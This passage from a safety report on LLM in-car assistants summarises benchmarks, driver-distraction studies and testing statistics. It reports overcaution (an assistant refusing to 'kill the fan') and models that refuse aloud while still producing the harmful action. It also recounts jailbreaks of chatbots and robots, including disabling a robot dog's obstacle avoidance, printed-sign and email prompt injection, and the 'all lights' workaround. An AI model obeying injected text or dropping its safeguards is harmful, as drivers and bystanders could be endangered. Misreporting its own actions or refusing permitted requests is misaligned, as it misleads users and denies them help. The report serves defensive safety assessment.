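The written instructions still helped, but much less than one would expect from the score of 94.5 per cent. Matveev's result is the most striking, because the code made a much weaker model as reliable as GPT-5.5 with the same code. Even then, 12 of the 30 tasks failed at least once. The result for Claude Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret, because Bouchekir and colleagues compare it with a baseline of 15 tasks that seems to be the one for GPT-5.6-Sol. The difference of one task could therefore come from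 the model or from the checks.

Bouchekir and colleagues' entry did worst on ambiguous requests, passing 4 of 10. They explain that code can check whether the assistant asked the driver a question, but not whether it should have asked one. A fixed rule also could not determine which lamps a driver means by "kill the lights".

### Missing warnings and wrong explanations

An assistant that only answers questions can also fail in ways that affect safety. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes a contest to find questions for which an assistant leaves out a warning from the owner's manual. For example, an assistant might explain how to turn on adaptive cruise control in bad weather without warning that the weather can interfere with it.

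Four teams submitted programs that generate such questions. Each program had two hours per run to test two assistants, one open-source and one supplied by BMW. The organizers used manuals for two vehicles and ran each assistant with GPT-4o-mini and with GPT-5-Chat. Questions had to be in English and under 25 words. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer had left out a relevant warning.

The failure rates were high, but they depended heavily on which program supplied the questions. For BMW's assistant with GPT-4o-mini and the first manual, a warning was missing in 45 per cent of the answers to questions from the program Exida, 15 per cent for CRISP and 23 per cent for a simple baseline that picked warnings at random. With GPT-5-Chat, Exida's rate fell to 37 per cent, while CRISP's rose to 35 per cent. The open-source assistant usually did worse, with a failure rate of up to 88 per cent.

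Some of the questions were more natural than others. One asked whether a driver rushing to the airport with a young child in freezing temperatures could pull over to check the child seat. Real drivers ask strange questions too, but probably less often.

The judge also made mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.824 out of 1 on 1,000 test cases. F1 combines the share of real failures a judge finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The test also rewards an assistant that reads out every possible warning, which may not be what a driver needs at a junction.

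Another BMW assistant, CarExpert, also uses the owner's manual to answer questions. In *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models*, Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues (2025) collected 103 of its answers to questions written by BMW experts. Experts judged whether each answer matched the manual and addressed the question. Giebisch and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3 could do this checking instead.

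With a simple prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 90 per cent of the answers for relevance and 92 per cent for consistency with the manual. These figures measure GPT-4's performance as a judge, not CarExpert's accuracy. They are less impressive if most of the answers were good. If experts approve 90 answers out of 100, a judge that approves everything will agree with them 90 per cent of the time.

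CarExpert confused the car's standby state with its idle state and mistook the "welcome window", a greeting on the screen, for a function that opens the side windows. Its worst mistake was about the lane change warning light, which indicates a vehicle in the blind spot or one approaching from behind in the next lane. CarExpert said the light meant that a vehicle was crossing from the left and that the driver had to brake or swerve immediately. A driver who believed this might brake hard for no reason on a motorway. None of the automatic judges assessed these three examples correctly, so an automated test could have missed a dangerous answer.

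### What each test counts as a failure

The same behaviour can pass one of these tests and fail another, so their percentages are not comparable.

| Test | What counts as a failure | What the researchers counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorization benchmark | The wrong one of seven decisions | Written scenarios |
| Talk2Drive | A refusal, a dangerous choice or a long delay | Spoken commands |
| CAR-bench | Any failed check in any of three attempts | Tasks with several steps |
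| DeepTest | A missing warning, according to a language model | Questions from a test program |
| CarExpert | A disagreement between the automatic judge and an expert | Answers from the assistant |

Few of these failures would be hazards under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, and some would do no harm. In one CAR-bench task described by Wu and colleagues, the driver asks for the headlights when the low beams are already on. GPT-5.5 failed because it turned on the low beams again, which changed nothing, instead of asking about the high beams.

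In another task, the windscreen is fogging up, but the researchers removed the tool that controls the fan. GPT-5.5 turned on the defroster anyway and didn't mention that the fan was off. With Wu and colleagues' instructions, it declined to turn on the defroster and explained why, which counted as a success. A driver who can't see out might prefer an assistant that turns on whatever it can and then mentions the fan, but this would probably break the benchmark's rules.

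### Why there is no rate per kilometre or per hour

Calculating how often an assistant wrongly carries out a command on the road requires at least three numbers: how many commands people give per hour, what share of those the assistant should not simply execute, and how often it executes one of these anyway. The authorization benchmark estimates only the third.

How often an assistant makes a false execute in ordinary use depends partly on how often people give it commands it shouldn't execute. Suppose people give an assistant five commands an hour, and it makes false executes at GPT-4o's rate of 2 in 161. If one command in 100 is one it shouldn't execute, there will be a false execute about every 1,600 hours. If only one in 10,000 is, there will be one about every 160,000 hours. In the benchmark, four out of five commands were of this kind because the researchers wanted to test the boundaries,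 and they warn against reading their error rates as the probability of an incident.

Even that calculation assumes that the benchmark's difficult commands resemble the ones people give on the road. It also counts false executes, not injuries. False executes range from unlocking a parked car for the wrong person to turning off lane assist on a motorway. To estimate a rate of harm, we would also need to know the driving situation, whether other software blocked the command and whether the driver could recover. The small number of scenarios, discussed in a later section, adds further uncertainty.

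OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer generations of models than any tested here, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models are several generations old. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but carmakers don't always use the largest or newest ones, because speed and cost matter in a car. Mercedes-Benz, for example, plans to run smaller models on board. The results for small models may therefore stay relevant longer than those for the old flagship models.

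Carmakers can find the missing numbers more easily than outside researchers. Their logs could show how many commands drivers give, in which situations, and how often someone immediately reverses the assistant's action. A reversal doesn't always mean that the assistant made a mistake, but people could check a sample of reversals to get a first estimate of mistakes per hour of driving.

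## Experiments in which someone tries to manipulate the system

An attacker needs only one wording that works, so an assistant's error rate on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how well it resists manipulation. Researchers have to measure that resistance separately. Most of them have tested chatbots and robots, and very few have tested cars.

### How hard it is to jailbreak current chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested the four most widely used chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Investigators asked for help planning a car bombing or an attack on the power grid (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). All four chatbots resisted in some way, such as by refusing or suspending the account, but the investigators got past this every time with common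 techniques and obtained a workable plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. GAO gave each chatbot only one of the two scenarios, so the result shows that all four can be jailbroken but not how often an attempt succeeds.

Carmakers also use three of these four systems. Tesla uses Grok, and *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz's assistant runs on Gemini and Volkswagen's on ChatGPT. The versions in cars may have different instructions and safeguards from the ones GAO tested.

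The effort needed varies widely between models. The non-profit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as hacking or biological weapons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. GAO's success against Claude and ChatGPT does not contradict this, because GAO needed only one plan from each, not a universal jailbreak. The estimates cover the cost of finding a jailbreak, not of reusing one that somebody has already published.

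The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For some models, however, its experts need more and more time to find one. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, which matters if a carmaker chooses such a model to run on board.

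The newest models resist most attempts to get help with the most dangerous topics. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. People can try more than once, and a later section shows how repeated attempts change the chance of success.

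These figures probably make models look better protected than they would be in a car. AI companies have worked hard to stop their models from helping with weapons. They have much less reason to train a model not to turn off headlamps, which is harmless in a garage. A rule about headlamps is more likely to come from the carmaker's written instructions. Those may hold for closer to Davies' 10 minutes than the 5 hours for biology.

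Speech may also affect how easily an assistant can be manipulated, since some newer assistants process sound directly. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compared ten such models without added defences. On average, the models complied with 7 per cent of harmful requests when not manipulated and 24.5 per cent across five kinds of attack. The most effective attack succeeded 46 per cent of the time.

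### Printed signs that redirect a machine

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University tested whether text in a camera's view could change what a machine does. They used GPT-4o and InternVL, which both interpret images and text; InternVL is small enough to run on a vehicle's own hardware. They designed signs for three tasks using one set of images, then tried them on images they had held back. They also tested printed signs on a small robot car in a university corridor. Another robot blocked the car's path, so the correct decision was to stop, and the sign was meant to make the car go.

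The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attackers wanted, with and without a sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone identifies a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Model chooses a manoeuvre from driving photos | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
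| Robot car, sign on the robot in front | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign show how often a model gives the wrong answer by itself. InternVL chose the attackers' manoeuvre in a third of the driving photos without a sign and about half of those with one, but both figures have a margin of error of at least 15 percentage points, so the sign's effect is uncertain. The effect on GPT-4o is clear. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it is better at reading, so switching to a more capable model won't necessarily make an assistant harder to manipulate.

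In one case, GPT-4o's output warned that the robot car could collide with something if it moved forward, but still included an instruction to go because of the sign. The model had detected the danger but gave more weight to a stranger's text. This is the most relevant result for in-car assistants, which take in text from strangers even though they don't steer.

The robot-car percentages count the model's commands in response to photos from the car's camera, not collisions. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that the printed signs did override the car's navigation. Nobody tested a full-size car on a road. In a simulated flight where each decision affected what happened next, a sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92 per cent of runs.

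Burbano and colleagues also gave the attackers knowledge of the machine's task and standing instructions, and let them practise on the model beforehand. A person holding up a sign at a junction would normally have neither advantage, but someone attacking a mass-market assistant could buy or rent the same car and practise for weeks.

### The Pennsylvania robots

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024), a University of Pennsylvania study, describes the best-known experiments on jailbreaking robots. The researchers tested three systems: a driving model called Dolphins, a wheeled robot that used GPT-4o to plan, and the Go2, a robot dog on general sale that used GPT-3.5. They chose seven harmful actions for each system, such as colliding with a person, and tried each action five times.

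When the researchers made harmful requests directly, the driving model Dolphins complied in 5 of 35 attempts, the wheeled robot in 1 and the robot dog in 3. When they used an automated method for finding jailbreaks, all three complied every time. Simpler methods with fixed wordings succeeded in at least 30 of 35 attempts on each system. Dolphins only wrote dangerous driving plans, while the robot dog physically carried out its instructions.

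The Go2 experiment is the most similar to a manipulated car assistant. The researchers had no access to the robot dog's internal software and spoke their prompts through its phone app. They also got it to turn off its obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into anything in front of it. They could do this because the maker had included obstacle avoidance among the functions the language model could operate. A carmaker that lets its assistant switch off lane assist or a drowsiness alarm creates the same vulnerability.

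The FAR.AI and AISI results show that the best-protected models have become much harder to jailbreak, so we can't assume that a current model would also fail 35 times out of 35. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) also points out that such attacks require a lot of computing and considerable access to the model.

However, Robey and colleagues' explanation for their results still applies. Unlike instructions for making a bomb, which are harmful wherever someone reads them, a command to walk forward is harmful only if somebody is in the way, so a model can't detect the danger from the words alone. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) exploited this weakness in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, using more recent tests in simulators and with a real robot arm. They replaced openly harmful requests with actions that each looked innocent, and reported attack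 success rates up to 53 per cent higher than those of earlier methods.

### Making a model speak and making a machine act

Jailbreaking a chatbot only produces text, but an attack on an in-car assistant must also get the vehicle to carry out a tool call. The evidence suggests that models refuse requests for actions less reliably than requests for text, but also that attackers often fail at the last step.

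In the clearest comparison of refusals, GPT-4o complied with 12 per cent of harmful requests as a chatbot. When it could operate a web browser, it complied with 74 per cent without any jailbreak, and with all of them under a combination of attacks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) collects these and similar results, including a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6 per cent of malicious tasks although the underlying model had refused all of them in conversation. The models are old, but the gap is a good reason not to use a chatbot's refusal rate as an estimate for an assistant with tools.

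A request that gets past the safeguards may still not be carried out. In a preliminary simulation by Huang and colleagues with a small Llama model, openly harmful requests got past the safeguards less than 55 per cent of the time, and the simulated robot carried out less than 30 per cent of those that did. Breaking the requests into innocent-looking actions got many more of them past the safeguards, but the robot still often failed to carry them out because some of the plans were impossible in its surroundings.

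This second obstacle would give a car little protection. A robot arm has to find an object, pick it up and move it without mistakes, whereas turning off the headlamps takes a single tool call in a format the model routinely uses. The attacker would still have to get past the vehicle's own software, if it checks the call at all.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes models that refuse a command verbally but still generate the harmful action. A tester who only listened to the assistant would wrongly conclude that the safeguards had worked. Manipulation tests in cars therefore have to record the assistant's tool calls and what the equipment did, as well as the spoken answers.

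### Attacks on cars and their voice systems

Researchers have attacked parts of the path from a stranger's words to a car's equipment in several studies. In *Exploring Vulnerabilities in Voice Command Skills for Connected Vehicles* (2024), researchers from Buffalo and Clemson universities targeted Alexa skills, third-party apps for Amazon's voice assistant. Some carmakers offer skills that let owners send commands to their cars, and the researchers showed that a malicious skill could intercept commonly used commands meant for those skills. The weakness was in how Alexa chose between skills, not in a language model. Intercepting a command doesn't give an attacker control of the car, but an owner might believe that the doors had locked when the command had never arrived.

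Older research on voice control focused on sounds altered so that a machine would recognize them as commands. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) found that these sounds often failed when they travelled through the air, and that attackers needed to know details such as the model of the device. Language models remove much of this difficulty because an attacker can use ordinary sentences, which any working microphone will pick up.

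The strongest evidence about messages from strangers comes from homes rather than cars. Nassi and colleagues, whose risk ratings an earlier section described, demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants by hiding instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. When the user asked about upcoming meetings or new messages, the assistant could follow those instructions and open the windows or turn on the boiler. The assistants were on general sale, and the attackers needed only the victim's email address to reach them. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

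They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Before the paper came out, Google had added several defences, including filters for suspicious instructions and more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. The demonstrations are therefore good evidence that text written by a stranger can make an assistant operate physical equipment, but weak evidence of how today's Gemini would respond to such attacks. Prompt injection remains a general problem. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that a growing number of researchers think it can be contained but probably never eliminated.

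The same attack is easy to imagine in a car. Stappen and colleagues, from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, note that production assistants can already operate the climate control, windows and lighting. They distinguish between how a malicious text reaches the assistant and what later causes the assistant to read it, since a message can sit unread until the driver asks for it. They also warn that drivers, busy with the road, may confirm requests they would otherwise question, which would weaken one of Google's remedies. Their software suggests possible attack routes, but they did not try any of them on a car. *Invisible Commands, Real Consequences*, by the security company VicOne, likewise describes a hypothetical scenario, worth testing, in which a car's assistant reads aloud a message with hidden instructions.

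BMW researchers have come close to the missing experiment in two studies. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tried malicious prompts on general language models, but tested an in-car system only on recommending places to visit. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes tests of a BMW assistant that runs on GPT-5 and controls car functions, but the researchers were looking for ordinary failures. In one of these, the assistant refused a harmless request to turn off a reading light and the climate control and to "kill the fan", probably because it treated "kill" as a sign of malice. Stricter filters against manipulation could make such refusals more common.

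No public study has manipulated a production in-car assistant into operating a safety-relevant vehicle function. The closest is the Zeekr owners' informal headlamp test, but it isn't known whether a language model handled their requests. Carmakers may have done such experiments privately. One obstacle for outsiders is that the rules can depend on whether the car is moving, as Tesla's and Xiaomi's do for the headlamps, so a successful jailbreak in a parked car would show little about what the assistant would do on the road. Researchers would need a test track, or a way to make a stationary car register a speed of 100 km/h.

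## Studies of drivers who talk to assistants

Studies of drivers can help engineers rate controllability. A driver talking to an assistant may take longer to notice that the headlamps are off, and may not check if the assistant has just said they are on. ISO lists user confusion, overload and inattentiveness among the interface problems that ISO 21448 covers, and an assistant's speech can cause all three.

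### Distraction before and after language models

Researchers measured the distraction from voice systems long before cars had language models. A 2013 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, rated activities on a scale from 1 (undistracted driving) to 5 (a hard test of arithmetic and memory). The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported scores of 1.21 for listening to the radio, 2.27 for a hands-free call and 3.06 for handling messages by voice, even though the speech system recognized every command.

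Later work for the foundation found that drivers could remain distracted for up to 27 seconds after using the worst voice systems and for more than 15 seconds after using the best, according to Automotive Fleet. Streetsblog (2015) reported that practice did not reduce distraction in a study of 257 drivers, and that older drivers were more distracted than younger ones.

The most detailed newer evidence comes from Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*. They recruited 32 people to get a balanced sample of 24, who drove on public roads in Maryland while talking to Gemini Live, Google's conversational assistant. A device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver had 2.5 seconds to press a switch on one finger before it counted as a miss. Eye-tracking glasses recorded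 where the driver was looking.

| Task while driving | Missed vibrations | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following directions on the screen | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s |
| Gemini, single question | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s |
| Gemini, longer conversation | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s |
| Arithmetic and memory test | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s |

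The totals in the last column are hard to compare because the tasks lasted from about half a minute to six minutes, so the miss rates are more informative. Compared with following directions, a longer conversation with Gemini raised the miss rate by 0.63 standard deviations, as much as a phone call did. The memory test raised it by 1.04. Drivers in a longer conversation also responded about a tenth of a second more slowly to the vibrations they noticed. The distraction did not grow as conversations went on, at least up to 14 exchanges or six minutes.

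Most drivers did not feel this extra load. The median rating for the mental effort of talking to Gemini was 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as for following directions. A carmaker therefore can't rely on drivers to notice that a conversation is distracting them.

These results suggest that talking to an assistant is no more distracting than a phone call, whereas using a voice system in 2013 was more distracting than one. The comparison is rough, because composing an email is harder than chatting. Talking is still not easy. Judging by the miss rates, the difficulty of a conversation with Gemini was about 60 per cent of the way from following directions to the memory test. On the 2013 scale, a hands-free call was only about a third of the way up, although that scale used a different baseline.

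The new study by Monk and colleagues can't confirm or revise the other older findings. It measured distraction during conversations but not afterwards. Its drivers were no older than 60, and all of them already used a voice assistant at least three times a week. Google paid for the study, helped to conceive it and had a say in the decision to publish.

### Whether a phone call is a safe benchmark

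Monk and colleagues conclude that their findings support the safe use of such assistants in cars, because hands-free calls are low-risk. They cite several studies that recorded people's everyday driving and found no more crashes or near-crashes during conversations. However, *Talking-associated cognitive loads degrade the quality of gaze behavior*, published in 2025, cites research in which using a phone made a crash four times as likely, whether or not the phone was hands-free. If that is right, being no worse than a phone call does not make an assistant safe.

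The usual explanation for the more reassuring studies is that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving a larger gap or stopping talking when the traffic gets difficult. But they can only do this if they see the difficulty coming. If a manipulated assistant turns off the headlamps in mid-conversation, the driver is already distracted when the emergency begins.

The Maryland study provides little evidence about such moments. When a learner stopped abruptly in front of the test car, the experimenter paused the task until the driver felt ready to continue. The researchers also left out trials with driving mistakes or unusually difficult traffic. These choices make sense in a study of ordinary workload, but controllability concerns how drivers handle difficult moments.

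### When talking helps

In a simulator study, drivers were steadier with an assistant than without one. For *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), Bond, Choe and colleagues had 40 people with an average age of 24 complete three drives of about 15 minutes each. One drive had no assistant, one had an assistant that made only scripted remarks, and one had an assistant based on GPT-4 that the driver could talk to freely. Each drive included four stressful events, such as a child stepping into the road or another car cutting in.

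With the GPT-4 assistant, sideways acceleration varied 22 per cent less than with no assistant, forward acceleration 15 per cent less and position in the lane 16 per cent less. All three differences were statistically significant. Bond and colleagues suggest that drivers chose to talk at undemanding moments. In the Maryland study, the experimenter decided when drivers talked, which may be one reason conversation looks more harmful there. The two studies also measured different things, as Bond and colleagues analysed how steadily people drove, not how quickly they reacted to the child or the other car.

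Talking to an assistant is easier to justify when the driver is tired. ETSC's *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers from the UK and China simulated late-night drives. Drivers who answered an assistant's questions or repeated its phrases felt less sleepy, kept their lane better and paid more attention to the road. These active tasks worked better than listening.

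Voice control can also replace more distracting manual controls. Monk and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it led to shorter glances and less time looking away from the road. Drivers in their own study still had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini. Those who asked only one question looked at the road for an average of 3.9 seconds between glances away from it, less than the six seconds that other researchers consider enough to regain awareness of the traffic. A wake phrase might avoid some of those glances.

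An assistant might help drivers who are already distracted. Nazar, Selim and colleagues (2025), in *Situational perception in distracted driving*, built one that describes the road ahead from camera images and location data. Its spoken alerts were correct 85.7 per cent of the time and took 1.74 seconds on average. At that accuracy, about one alert in seven would be wrong, so the benefit depends on how drivers respond to wrong alerts.

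### Whether drivers believe wrong answers

Drivers do ask assistants for advice that affects safety. One of Bond and colleagues' participants asked, "can I actually overtake this vehicle ahead?" and another asked whether to go around some people, though the assistant had no view of the simulated road.

The GPT-4 assistant failed to deal adequately with about 35 per cent of requests, yet 25 of 39 drivers preferred it to the alternatives, and drivers rated it more competent than the scripted assistant. Many of the failures came from poor connections, misheard speech and delays, which are easy to notice, so these results don't prove that drivers overlooked its mistakes. They felt more emotional trust in it than in the scripted assistant but did not consider it significantly more reliable. Some tested it with questions such as what two plus two is, and a few chose not to talk to it at all.

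Evidence from outside cars is less reassuring. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people followed an AI's advice over experts' advice, even when the AI's advice contradicted clear evidence. In another, people who could use AI to answer medical questions checked fewer facts and did worse. Drivers have less time to check than people at a desk, and some have followed satellite navigation onto closed roads.

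*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports the closest experiment in a driving context. It exposed 232 people to errors in a simulated self-driving car's explanations of its own decisions. People who already trusted such cars gave higher ratings for measures such as comfort and reliance. But the participants were passengers, so the study can't show whether a driver would act on a false answer.

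A false answer about the car itself may be especially convincing. Hardin (2026) points out in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* that assistants often speak as if they were the car, although they are usually separate from the software that drives it. They may explain a manoeuvre without access to the real reason for it. Hardin says nobody has studied how people react when they find this out. Giving the two systems separate voices may not be enough, since an earlier study found no significant difference in trust when it tried this.

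*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) raises the related possibility that an assistant's good advice makes drivers rely on it more for driving. Someone who has had good restaurant tips from an assistant for a year might believe it when it says that lane centring is on. ISO recognizes overconfidence as a cause of misuse, and it would be indirect misuse if a driver stopped watching the road for this reason.

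This kind of trust takes time to develop. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, a 2026 study, people drove a partially automated car five times. Their trust was 0.93 standard deviations higher before the fourth drive than before the first, and it fell after the system failed on the fifth. The study didn't test assistants, but it suggests that single-session experiments underestimate how much owners will trust an assistant after months of use.

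### From a driver study to a controllability rating

Engineers could apply these results to the lane-centring example, where the illustrative ratings were C1 for an attentive driver and C3 for an inattentive one. A driver talking to an assistant is somewhere in between. In the Maryland study, such drivers looked at the road most of the time but missed about 50% more vibrations than drivers who were only following directions. An engineer could reasonably choose C2, which gives ASIL C.

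That would still be a judgement, because a driver who misses a vibration on the collarbone might still notice a car drifting out of its lane, and losing the headlamps on a dark road is much harder to miss. To measure controllability directly, researchers would have to make the failure happen during a conversation and record how many drivers recovered. They would also need larger samples. Even if all 24 drivers recovered, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 88 per cent of similar drivers would.

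People may also drive more carefully in a study than they do alone. The Maryland drivers wore eye-tracking glasses and had an experimenter in the car. But they also had to respond to the vibrations, which ordinary drivers don't do. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

The more serious gap is that the assistants in these studies did not behave as if someone had manipulated them. They didn't falsely confirm that the headlamps were on, undo the driver's corrections or insist on an immediate answer. Researchers could test these behaviours safely in a simulator. Bond and colleagues had a hidden operator play some of the assistant's lines, and the operator could play a false confirmation in the same way. Jonsson, Harris and colleagues, from Toyota and Stanford University, used a simulator years ago to study how accurate an in-car information system has to be for drivers to respond well to it.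 A similar study of an assistant could measure how long drivers take to notice a false statement and whether they can still recover.

Such an experiment should also include the ways a driver can recover. A driver who can reach a physical switch doesn't need the assistant. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* reports that cars now need physical controls for functions such as the wipers to get the top safety rating.

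A planned US study will fill only part of the gap. In February 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, announced that it would study how voice commands affect distraction and mental workload. According to Consumer Reports' *CR comments to NHTSA on proposed information collection*, participants will do three common tasks by voice and by touchscreen, plus one by voice only. Consumer Reports objected that the plan did not explicitly include driving without these tasks. Without that comparison, the study could show whether voice distracts drivers less than a touchscreen, but not how much either distracts them.

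### The European Statement of Principles

For problems with the driver interface, ISO 21448 refers engineers to the European Statement of Principles, a set of voluntary design rules. The version in the European Commission's *safe and efficient in-vehicle information and communication systems* (2008) is still in force. However, the Commission did not intend these rules for voice-controlled systems, which include in-car assistants, because of a "lack of comprehensive research results and scientific proof".

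Much of the Commission's guidance would suit assistants anyway. One of its design goals is that drivers can choose when to interact with a system and anticipate how much attention it will need. The drivers in Bond and colleagues' study largely had that choice, but the Maryland drivers did not. The Commission also warns that a lower workload is not necessarily better, which fits the results for drowsy drivers.

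Several principles would rule out things that a manipulated assistant might do:

- The driver should control the pace and not have to give time-critical responses. An assistant that demands an answer within seconds would break this rule.
- The driver should be able to turn down any distracting sound. SoundBlast, the app that kept returning the volume to maximum, did the opposite.
- The system should not interfere with controls needed for driving or disable safety systems. This covers both the headlamps and the drowsiness alarm.

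The Commission requires systems to respond promptly to manual input but left "timely" undefined for speech, saying there was too little experience to define it. Laboratory tests have since provided some of that experience. Feakins and colleagues, for example, recorded a delay of 105 seconds.

The Statement is clearer than ISO 21448 on misuse. It states that drivers should preferably be unable to use functions they shouldn't use while the car is moving, even through reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Commission's example is a television that switches off when the handbrake is released. A driver can get round this by leaving the handbrake partly on, and the Commission expects the maker to prevent this or at least warn clearly against it. It does not expect makers to anticipate "sophisticated technical measures". Asking an assistant to turn off "all lights" instead of the headlamps is much more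 like the handbrake trick than like a sophisticated technical measure.

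## How much testing can show about unknown unsafe scenarios

Once somebody finds a phrase like "turn off all lights", which got past Zeekr's rule for the headlamps, the carmaker can block it. Knowing how many other such phrases remain is much harder. ISO 21448 also requires engineers to show that the risk from situations nobody has thought of is acceptably small.

### The four scenario areas

ISO sorts scenarios by whether they cause dangerous behaviour and whether the engineers know about them. The examples below are hypothetical.

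| Area | Scenario | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | The driver of a parked car asks for the reading lamps to go off |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Testers have found that "all lights" includes the headlamps of a moving car |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A dialect word that nobody has tested also turns them off |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Nobody has tested a certain nickname for the lamps, but the assistant understands it |

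If a tester discovers the dialect word, that scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. Once the maker fixes the problem and checks the fix, it moves to Area 1. A jailbreak belongs in this scheme only if the maker treats it as foreseeable misuse rather than feature abuse.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out in its summary of the standard that the size of an area is the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A car with a hundred undiscovered phrases that turn on the seat heating is safer than a car with one undiscovered phrase that turns off the headlamps.

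Clause 10 of the standard covers known scenarios. Engineers test the components and then the whole vehicle against the dangerous scenarios on their list, and check that the probability of dangerous behaviour meets the validation target. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios. Engineers can't write a test for a scenario that nobody has described, so they use methods that might encounter one, such as random inputs, long drives, test fleets and worst-case analysis. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Under Clause 13, the search continues through field monitoring after the car goes on sale.

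The experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed for their 2020 study agreed that Area 3 is unlikely ever to be empty. How much testing is enough was also unresolved, and the 2019 specification only recommended that engineers choose a test length and justify it. Becker and colleagues distinguish testing to find new dangerous scenarios from testing to demonstrate that the system is safe. If the demonstration tests still turn up many new scenarios, the search probably wasn't thorough enough.

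### What a test without failures shows

Suppose an assistant handles n requests without a single failure. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up. If the true rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent, because a system with a higher rate would pass all 300 less than one time in 20. After 3,000 such trials the bound is 0.1 per cent, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. These bounds hold only if the trials are independent and representative of real use.

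*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this kind of test as well established, particularly in mechanical and electrical engineering. An annex to ISO 21448 contains a version for driving distance. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the standard's example uses a confidence level of only 67 per cent, and the standard doesn't prescribe one. Raising the example's level to 95 per cent would require about 2.7 times as much driving.

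Three million trials would be a lot for a car, but 100 copies of an assistant could run them as text in less than two days, at five seconds per request. A program could check each tool call for a headlamp command. Tests with real speech in a noisy cabin would take much longer.

A maker can also reduce the number of trials by estimating separately how often a situation arises and how often the assistant fails in it, a method from the same standard that Betschinske and colleagues describe. Suppose the target is at most one wrong headlamp command per million requests, and only one request in 10,000 in the maker's logs concerns lamps in a moving car. The assistant can then fail on up to one in 100 of those requests and still meet the target. About 300 trials with lamp requests, all without a failure, would demonstrate this, or 370 if the maker also allows for uncertainty in the logs. The trials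 would have to resemble the lamp requests that drivers actually make.

### Applying the bound to the authorization benchmark

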